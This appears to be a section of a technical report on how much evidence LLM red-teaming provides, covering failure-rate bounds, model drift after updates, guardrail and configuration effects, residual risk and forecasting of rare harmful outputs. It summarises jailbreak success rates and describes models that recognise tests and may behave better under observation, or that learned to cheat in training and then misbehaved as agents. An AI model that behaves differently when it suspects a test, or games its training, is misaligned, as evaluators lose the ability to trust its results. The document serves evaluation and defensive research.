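Suppose a red-team campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean campaign, one that finds no failure, then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. From even odds, one clean campaign lowers the probability that the system is unsafe to 10%, and a second lowers it to about 1%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds, so each clean campaign provides 3.17 bits. If the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, testers would need about 4,400 random prompts with no failures to get as much evidence as two clean campaigns provide.

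The attack success rate alone can't show whether a campaign has this power. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and also 90% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a system provides no information, because that result is equally likely for both kinds. If the figures are 90% and 85%, five clean campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign by the team in the first example. A team that never breaks an acceptable system can also provide weak evidence. If it breaks 30% of unsafe systems, each clean campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.7, so it would need seven to cut those odds to a tenth or less.

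Kaur's 90% and 10% are hypothetical, and a developer who claims figures like these has to measure both. To measure the first, Kaur proposes a positive control, a model known to have the weakness, which the red team attacks in the same way as the real target. She writes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. The second figure is harder to measure because it requires models that there is already good reason to consider acceptable. A developer who can only show that q₀ is below some level can use that level to estimate the strength of the evidence cautiously.

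The measurements would be expensive. Even if a team broke every control model, it would need 29 of them to show, with 95% confidence, that it breaks at least 90% (0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05). It would also have to test 29 acceptable models, and break none, to show that it breaks at most 10% of those. The team would therefore need 58 campaigns before the first one that found no failure in a target could count for the full 3.17 bits. Developers could reuse the results for later targets, but only if the team and its methods stayed much the same. An automated attack program could run the campaigns more cheaply than people could.

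The controls must also resemble the target. A weakness that engineers planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose in training. And if the target detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, a red team will succeed less often against it than against the controls, so finding no failure will be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

Dividing systems into two kinds creates a further problem, because this calculation counts a system as "unsafe" only if the team would usually break it. That leaves out a system whose only jailbreak is very hard to find. If the team would break such a system 11% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a campaign that finds no failure barely changes the odds between them. Skilled red-teaming can give good evidence against the kinds of weakness the team is good at finding, but for other kinds q₁, the chance that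 the team breaks the system, could be close to zero.

### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers had much the same argument about safety-critical software in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined requirements such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They began with the same formula, treating each input as a trial with a constant probability of failure. A system that just met the requirement would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait over a million years for a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

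They then considered two ways around this. The first was to extrapolate from the progress of repairs. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs from a program had cut its failure rate from nearly every input to fewer than one in 1,000. If that trend had continued, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. The second was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² inputs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

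Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and a program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t + t₀).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance that it will run for a billion hours without failing must first watch it do so for a billion hours, or must have had strong grounds for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini looked for such grounds in a company's record, its methods and formal proofs, and found that combining these helped somewhat but not enough. They also insisted that test cases be statistically representative of real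 use.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back on the disagreement over their 1993 argument. They describe respected engineers who think probabilities are the wrong tool for design faults, and others who used the argument to defend certifying aircraft without the missing evidence. They also correct people who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had claimed only that every kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and on the money available for testing.

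Testing to the required reliability is more affordable for a language model than it was for a flight computer, because nobody requires a chatbot to fail less than once in a billion hours and testers can run many copies at once. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million prompts without a failure. At one second per prompt, 100 copies would finish in under nine hours, so Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 looks low if sending prompts is the main cost. Littlewood and Strigini described the same change for ordinary software in 2011. As computers became cheaper, they wrote, doubt shifted from whether the test was long enough to whether the testing equipment and the judge of correct output could be trusted. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would raise about 300 false alarms in three million prompts, and people would have to check each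 one. The bound also requires prompts that are independent and drawn as users draw them, and attackers do not choose theirs at random.

The experiment with 27 versions has a parallel in red-teaming. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written separately will tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Similarly, some jailbreaks are presumably harder for every team to find. If the results of the campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones were independent, five clean campaigns would cut the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of about 59,000 (15.85 bits). But suppose 5% of unsafe systems have only weaknesses that none of these teams would ever find, and the teams break enough of the rest to keep the average at 90%. Five clean campaigns then cut the odds by a factor of about 12, because almost all the unsafe systems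 that pass all five belong to that 5%.

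## Why a result holds for one date and one configuration

The calculations so far assume that the system in use is the one the red team attacked, and that it faces the same attacks. Both the system and the attacks can change after the test. The provider, which runs the model and sells access to it, can alter the model or its guardrails. The operator, which builds a product on the model, can alter its instructions, data or tools. Attackers can learn methods that nobody knew at the time of the test.

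### Changes by the provider

The best-known evidence of model drift comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4 was right 84.0% of the time in March and 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's drop probably had more to do with how it followed instructions than with its arithmetic. The June version ignored a request to reason step by step and answered "not prime" almost every time, which is correct for about half of such a list. It had also become less willing to answer sensitive questions.

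Customers could tell those two versions apart by their dates, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a larger reversal under a single name. Testers used ChatGPT-5 through the same API, the interface that lets programs use a model, in August and October 2025. Negative behaviours outweighed positive ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the positive ones were ahead by about as much. Different people ran the two rounds, so a difference in set-up might explain the reversal. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, which makes that less likely.

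Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's API name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten documented releases in 19 months. Seven of the nine providers they examined publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one in the safety report. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, uses family names for the models, while the API offers dated versions, so a reader can't tell which version OpenAI tested. Providers may well keep better records internally.

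In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change by monitoring 189 endpoints, each an address at which a provider serves one model, every hour for over four months. They sent each endpoint a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its most likely first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so they looked for shifts too large to be chance. At the six providers where changes were most frequent, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined monitoring, or a little over one per endpoint per year. The method can detect a single step of extra training, but it doesn't show what changed or whether the model became less safe.

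Some changes are accidental. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, including one that misrouted up to 16% of requests. In their own trial, Sonnet 4 produced a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but chance could also explain the result, because they saw replies to the same prompt pass in one run and fail in another.

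An openly announced update can also make a model less resistant to attack. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two kinds of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests against several Anthropic models. The attack success rate was 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the increase came from attacks that reword a request more persuasively, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The program that wrote the attacks had changed between the two rounds, so Franco defends the direction of the difference but not its size. Still, a customer who relied on Fable 5's results when upgrading would probably have overestimated Fable 5.1's resistance.

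### Changes by the operator

Three times in 2025, the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with modified standing instructions. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Grok's developer xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A red team that tested Grok the week before one of these changes would have tested different instructions.

Fine-tuning, in which an operator trains a model further on the operator's own data, can make misaligned answers more common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment by Dickson in which fine-tuning nine open models on insecure computer code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. The rate doubled when the tester asked for answers in a structured data format. Few businesses would knowingly train on insecure code, but they might not notice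 that their code was insecure. Kaplan also cites evidence that harmless training data can weaken a model's safety training.

A model's instructions can change without anyone deciding to change them, because many models receive today's date in their standing instructions and software fills it in automatically. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, collected 786 jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they repeated the test with that date, the model gave exactly the same replies, so every jailbreak worked again. When they tried eight other dates between 2024 and 2026 and kept everything else fixed, only 68% to 85% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the date. Over half failed on at least one of the eight dates, but only 2.5% failed on all of them.

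A developer who repairs a model and then replays old jailbreaks to check the repair may credit it with stopping attacks that failed only because the date had changed. None of the 11 widely used testing programs that Zahran and colleagues examined keeps the date constant by default. Their experiment doesn't show that some dates are safer overall, because it started with attacks that had succeeded in April. The number of successful attacks could only fall, and attacks that failed in April might work on another day.

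### Changes in what attackers know

A system can also become easier to attack without changing. New attacks raised the success rate against CAISI's agent from 11% to 81%. The agent already had these vulnerabilities, but nobody had yet worked out how to exploit them.

DeepInception, one of the jailbreak methods that Zahran and colleagues used, appeared in November 2023, after OpenAI had released the two versions of GPT-4 that Chen and his co-authors compared. No red team could have learned the method from the literature before those releases. Attackers also get better tools without inventing new methods. Franco used an open model to write his attacks. When he added Fable 5.1 some months later, he switched to a newer open model because the first was no longer the strongest available. He didn't run the two attack models against the same target, so his results don't show how much the newer one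 helped.

Old methods can also become less effective. Franco tried fixed disguises, such as ciphers and standard role-play templates, about 47,000 times each on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. A red team that relies on last year's list of attacks may therefore spend much of its time on methods that now rarely work and miss more effective ones.

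### Repairs made after the exercise

When a red team finds failures, the developer usually fixes them, but the team has not attacked the fixed system. A new filter adds a component between the user and the model. Retraining typically changes all of the model's weights, so it can affect replies to prompts unrelated to the failure.

Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat during training on coding tasks and then misbehaved in unrelated ways. The researchers gave it further safety training on chat-style prompts. It then did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent. A developer who had repeated only the chat tests would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

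Fable 5.1 may be another example. Under one of Franco's attacks, its failure rate on child-safety requests was 5.49%, compared with 10.17% for Fable 5, even though it was much worse at resisting persuasion. Franco takes the improvement as evidence that targeted repairs work, but his figures can't show whether Anthropic made one.

A developer can test the final version of a system before releasing it. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations of Opus 4.7 on the version that it released. If a final test finds failures and there is no time for another round, the developer must either release the system with known failures or repair it and release a version that is partly untested.

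### Counting the configurations

Ten settings that can affect a model's replies are its version, standing instructions, sampling settings, amount of reasoning, tools, data sources, input filter, output filter, numerical precision, and the software that manages long conversations. If each has only three options, the number of configurations is

3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Sending the 520 prompts in AdvBench once to every configuration would take about 30.7 million prompts, or nearly a year at one per second.

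This count exaggerates the difficulty for an operator with one product, who usually needs to test only the configuration that customers will use. It matters more to a provider whose model thousands of operators will configure in their own ways. If the effect of each setting did not depend on the other settings, the provider's testers could start from one configuration and change one setting at a time, which would take only 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 configurations.

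That shortcut fails when two settings matter only in combination. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice, and answers changed clearly only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A tester might check the fine-tuned model with reasoning on, then the original model with reasoning off, and miss the problem both times.

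Software testers partly solve this by choosing configurations so that every option of each setting appears at least once with every option of every other setting. Ten settings with three options each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of options, for a total of 405. One configuration includes 45 of these combinations, and fewer than 20 well-chosen configurations can include all 405. These tests may still miss problems that occur only when three particular options are combined.

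### What one setting can do

Two recent studies compared the same models with one setting off and on. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gave several models the harmful requests in AdvBench without a jailbreak, and varied whether the models reasoned before answering. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tested a guardrail of that name on 33 models under attack, with a judge scoring each reply from 0 to 10 for harm.

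| Model | Setting | Measure | Off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | Safe replies | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | Reasoning | Safe replies | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| 33 models together | Guardrail | Replies scored 8 to 10 | 49.8% | 26.9% |

Reasoning made both models in the table less safe, but in Kaplan's experiment it kept harmful tendencies out of the answers. Testers therefore can't assume that either mode, with or without reasoning, is safer, and Kaplan recommends testing both.

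With reasoning on, 86.2% of Pangu's replies counted as refusals but only 75.0% as safe, so at least 11% must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. The judge may have made mistakes, but Franco read some of the replies in his own study and found models that declined a request and then supplied the harmful content.

The same model can run with different software around it. Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. They also found that none of the seven providers with both an API and a public chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is using. A red team that tests through the API may therefore not know whether its result applies to the chatbot.

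A result also depends on the test's own settings, such as how replies are scored. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks in less widely used languages in two ways. Matching keywords in the replies gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following detailed scoring instructions gave 2.7%. Comparing a system before and after a change therefore requires the same scoring method both times.

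### Tests with the guardrails switched off

Testers sometimes remove a product's guardrails deliberately, and sometimes they have access only to the bare model. Testing without guardrails shows what the model can do if an attack gets past the filters or an operator leaves them out. It is the right test for a dangerous capability such as writing malicious software, because a filter that blocked the request would hide whether the model has that capability.

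Testing a model without its safeguards doesn't show how often the product fails. In the AlcaTRAz results, the share of the most harmful replies was nearly twice as high without safeguards as with them. A product could also fail more often than the bare model, because its tools and documents can introduce new weaknesses.

A developer cannot estimate how often a guarded model will give harmful replies by multiplying the unguarded rate by the share of attacks the guardrail usually misses. Attackers who can study a guardrail will prefer the attacks that get through. With the AlcaTRAz guardrail on, the most harmful replies were 54% as common as without it, but that figure holds only for the attacks in the study.

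A clean result with the guardrails on may depend entirely on one filter. If the operator later replaces that filter, the result no longer shows much about the product.

Published reports can mix figures for the released system with figures for other versions. Abraham and Bucknall note that some dangerous-capability figures for Opus 4.7 are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest figure is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a capability, but it may not describe the system that customers use.

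### When a model recognises the test

A model may also be able to tell a test from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models estimate the probability that records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests rather than real use. It measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher probability than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and leading closed models also scored well above chance. On some benchmarks, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave test records an average probability above 83% of being tests. This average means less by itself,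 because a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

These models were judging records, so the results don't show how often a model notices unprompted that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Every classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts, scoring above 0.7 on the same measure. Each model's internal activity therefore contains some information about the difference, even if the model never mentions it.

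A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it seems to be under observation and when it doesn't. Kaplan found as much drift on his most test-like questions as on the others. However, one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

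A clean result could be much weaker evidence if the model recognises even some of the prompts as tests. Suppose it recognises 80% of them and never fails on those, but fails at its normal rate on the rest. The test then measures only a fifth of the true harm rate, and the upper bound from 520 prompts with no failures rises from 0.57% to 2.9%. If the model recognised every test prompt, sending more of them wouldn't lower the bound.

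### When an old result still applies

Operators can reasonably object that most changes are harmless and that repeating a red-team exercise after every edit would waste money. Some evidence supports this objection. Zahran and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, and found that no date between 2024 and 2026 significantly changed how often any of six models refused them. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models. If that trend held everywhere, old results would tend to overstate the risk from known attacks.

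The trend toward safer models doesn't hold everywhere. Fable 5.1 seems to be an exception, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, although fewer refusals need not mean more harm. Some apparent progress also comes from changes in the tests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), attacks raised the share of unsafe replies by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition. The benchmark's developers warn against treating this as evidence of safer models, because the two editions used different systems, prompts, attacks and judges.

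A general trend doesn't prove that a particular update was harmless. The best reason to rely on an earlier result is proof that nothing relevant has changed. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. A tester who recorded the code can later confirm that Replicate is serving an identical copy. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that offers this. The operator would still have to check that its own instructions, tools and filters hadn't changed.

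If something has changed, the operator can measure how much. *RADE* (2026) recommends running both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set after each update. It defines drift, D, as the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes (such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person) for the same prompt. D can miss a change in the content of an answer, so testers also need to score the replies for harm.

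Comparing overall harm rates isn't enough, because the rate can stay the same even when some replies that were harmless become harmful. If a share u of replies goes from harmless to harmful and a share v goes the other way, the harm rate changes by only u − v, though u + v of the replies have changed. Zahran and colleagues saw this kind of cancellation in ordinary knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, where changing the date switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong but moved overall accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points.

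Some drift will appear even if the model has not changed, because its outputs vary from one run to the next. Kaplan therefore begins by comparing two samples from the same version. Suppose that 14 of 500 outcomes (2.8%) differ between two runs of the old version, and 20 (4.0%) differ between the old version and the new one. Chance could easily produce that gap, but by a rough calculation, so could a true increase of up to about 3.5 percentage points. The comparison may be good enough for a common fault such as rudeness, but it would be nearly useless for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts.

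Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider repeat its full evaluation if an update considerably improves the model's capabilities, changes its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or gives it a new dangerous capability. The provider would also update its documentation if replies drifted beyond a set threshold, and disclose any change to components such as instructions, filters or tools. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that providers could tune a model to the known prompts while its replies to other prompts drift.

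For red-teaming, disclosing a component change seems insufficient in some cases. An assistant that gains the ability to send e-mail can do harm that was impossible in any earlier test, so the operator should red-team it again. A spelling correction in its greeting probably needs only the fixed set of prompts. Chishti and colleagues suggest that operators set limits in advance for each kind of risk, such as no security violations in generated code, and hold back any update that exceeds them until someone reviews it.

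All these triggers respond to changes in the system, so none would alert an operator to a newly discovered attack. Majumdar and colleagues point out that threats and users' behaviour keep changing after an exercise, which is one argument for continuous testing. At a minimum, an operator should try any effective new attack on its own system soon after learning of it, even if the system has not changed since it passed.

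## How much risk remains after the exercise

An operator who tests again after every change and every new attack lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, and still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines residual risk as the risk that remains after risk treatment, a definition it takes from an international standard. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation can treat a risk by reducing it, transferring it to someone else, avoiding it or accepting it.

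NIST's glossary entry for *residual risk* gives three more definitions from its security publications. They refer to the risk left after an organisation has applied security measures, applied controls, or carried out its documented responses. In the framework, NIST also describes residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". That sum has to include failures that nobody has found, as well as known problems that the organisation has decided to tolerate, so no one can calculate it from a list. NIST seems to accept this, because it also asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure and to prepare for previously unknown ones. It warns that a risk is not necessarily high or low just because nobody can measure it.

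After a red-team exercise, the residual risk has four parts:

1. Failures that the team found and the developer did not fix. A developer might accept an occasional rude reply if the only available filter would also block many ordinary requests.
2. Failures that the developer believes it has fixed. A repair may stop the exact prompts in the team's report but miss close variants.
3. Kinds of failure that the team never met.
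4. Failures that later changes to the system create.

A developer can estimate the risk from unfixed failures fairly directly by repeating the attacks that caused them. To check a repair, someone has to attack the repaired system, and that doesn't always happen. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking whether the final set-up fixed the weakness.

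Later changes also need new tests, as the rise in successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 suggests. The risk from kinds of failure the team never found is the hardest to assess, because the team has no examples to repeat.

### From a rate to a number of failures

NIST wants a system's residual risk to stay within the organisation's risk tolerance, but leaves each organisation to set its own. It also thinks that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. To compare a risk with a tolerance, an operator needs to know how often the system fails, how bad each failure would be, and how much people will use the system.

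If a system responds harmlessly to 3,000 independent test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a million comparable requests would produce 1,000 failures on average. The true rate may be lower, but a test of this size cannot establish the far lower rates that large services need. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second International AI Safety Report. If each sent one request a week and one request in a million failed, there would be 700 failures a week.

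Repeated attempts help attackers in a similar way. An attacker with a 0.1% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in 1,000 tries with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The chance is about 10% after 100 tries and 95% after 3,000.

These two calculations rest on different assumptions. The figure of 1,000 failures assumes that users' requests resemble the test prompts and that the judge detects failures. It doesn't assume independence, because the average stays the same even if failures come in bursts, for example when a jailbreak spreads on a forum. The attacker's 63% assumes that tries are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If instead one attacker in 1,000 has a method that always works and the others have no working method, the average success rate is still 0.1%, but trying again helps nobody. CAISI's agent tests fell between these extremes,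 since 25 attempts helped a good deal but less than independence would imply. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 63%.

Systems with equal failure rates can also cause very different amounts of harm. For example, two shopping assistants might each fail once in 1,000 requests, one by giving a rude reply that costs the shop $1 in goodwill and the other by sending $500 to the wrong account. Over a million requests, the expected losses are $1,000 and $500,000. Expected loss is a poor guide to the worst harms, because even one failure may be intolerable, so the operator needs to know the chance of at least one.

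Jailbreaks for the same kind of harm also vary in severity. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, are most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They argue that a person without training would need detailed and accurate answers to many questions to carry out a complex scientific process, and could not check those answers independently. One leaked answer would therefore help such a person much less than a method that reliably produces all the answers they need.

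A jailbreak can also make the model less competent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attack success rate that counted both attacks equally would not show this difference. The researchers don't find the losses very reassuring, because attackers can probably develop methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

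### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

When a red team finds many failures, the pattern among them gives some information about what it has missed. The Good-Turing estimator, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the kinds of failure that the team has seen exactly once. If there are f₁ such kinds in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is roughly

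f₁ / n.

With 12 such kinds in 2,000 attempts, the estimate is 12/2,000, or 0.6%.

Of the 2,000 attempts, 12 revealed a kind of failure that no other attempt did. An attempt picked at random from the record therefore has a 12 in 2,000 chance of being one of these. The next attempt should have about the same chance of revealing a new kind, provided that the testers choose it in the same way. The team could then expect up to six new kinds in its next 1,000 attempts.

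This gives the chance of meeting a new kind, not the number of kinds left. A related formula, Chao1, gives a rough lower limit on that number as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If six kinds had occurred twice, the estimate would be 144/12, or 12 unseen kinds.

Marcel Böhme applied both formulas to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery". In fuzzing, one program automatically tests another by sending it huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme's "species" include the paths that inputs take through the tested program's code. Counting paths is useful because a campaign that has found no bug will still have covered many paths, some of them only once. If a bug lies on a path that no input has yet taken, the chance of finding that bug is at most the chance of reaching some new path.

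Red-teamers have no equally objective unit. A language model performs much the same calculations for every prompt, so people have to decide which failures belong to the same kind, and the estimate depends on their decision. A set of successful attacks may include many examples of each of AUTOPI's six classes, but only one example each of dozens of its 132 sub-techniques. The estimator is also useless when the team finds no failures, because f₁ is then zero and so is the estimate, even if the team made only ten attempts. In that case, the upper bound for zero failures is more useful.

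A more serious problem is that testers choose new inputs based on what they have already found. Many fuzzers do this too, producing variations of an input when it reaches new code. *STADS* examined the resulting bias, and Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later wrote a paper on residual risk in such fuzzers. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, cites that paper.

Human red-teamers probably adapt even more. A tester who finds a new jailbreak will naturally try it again to confirm it. If the team successfully repeats each of its 12 rare attacks once, f₁ and the estimate both fall to zero, although the team has learned nothing about the kinds it has not seen. The estimate will also be too low if the testers are improving, because their next attempt has a better chance than their past ones did, and it may be too high if they have used up their best ideas. A team could reduce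 these biases by writing a batch of attempts in advance and basing the estimate on that batch alone, but it could not then use the result of one attempt to improve the next.

Researchers are still working out how far to trust such estimates for ordinary software. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing them on artificial programs for which the right answer is known, and checking whether they change when the unit of sampling changes. Red-teamers could do the second check by sorting their findings in several ways.

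### Forecasting from a small test to a large volume

A known kind of failure could also be absent from a small test but appear among millions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast such failures. Their starting point is that most tests record only whether a reply was harmful, which discards information about near misses. A query that produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries will usually look harmless, but it is more dangerous than one that does so once in a billion.

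Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods from limited records. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They find that each tenfold increase in n tends to multiply −log Q(n) by the same factor. To make a forecast, they convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

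For example, suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 queries and about 1.69 for 100,000. The worst query would then produce a harmful reply about 0.56% of the time among 10,000 queries and 2.1% among 100,000, even though none of the original 1,000 did so more than about 0.1% of the time.

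The same forecast gives the chance of at least one harmful reply when every query receives a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This can be high even if every individual probability is low, because small chances accumulate over many queries.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten most dangerous. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

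The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that no attacker had requested. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance. For each set, they measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that involved seeking power. On individual questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

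A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 100 failures would count as accurate if the true number were 10 or 1,000. Most of the chemical and biological results also concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling any replies, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole replies and looked for a telling keyword. Those forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%, but they required 100 to 500 replies per query.

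The method relies on only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can distort it. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude because measuring the actual risk over billions of queries would have been too expensive. They expect it to work over larger ranges, but this is untested. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source and assumed that attackers do not adapt.

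### Attackers who search differently

Both estimators extrapolate from the testers' own search, so neither can account for an attacker who searches differently. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that, in fuzzing, the Good-Turing estimate applies only if the attacker has similar or fewer resources than the tester and a fuzzer that is no more efficient.

A red team that writes role-play prompts in English can use its results to estimate what more prompts of that kind would find. Those results give no information about how often an attack would succeed if it were written in Tagalog or used a technique published next year. Assuming the same success rate for such attacks can produce a large error. In CAISI's agent experiment, a tester could not have predicted the new attacks' success rate from that of the old ones.

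The estimates are still useful, mainly as warnings. If the Good-Turing estimate is high, even an attacker who imitates the red team has a good chance of finding something new, so the team should keep testing. A low estimate is reassuring only about attackers who imitate the team, because others may try different kinds of input.

### The Constitutional Classifiers record

Developers can check their confidence against what people find after an exercise ends. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's prompts and replies. The company trains the classifiers on examples that a model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

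Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind a prototype of these filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 of them actively took part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that obtained detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions they were given. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

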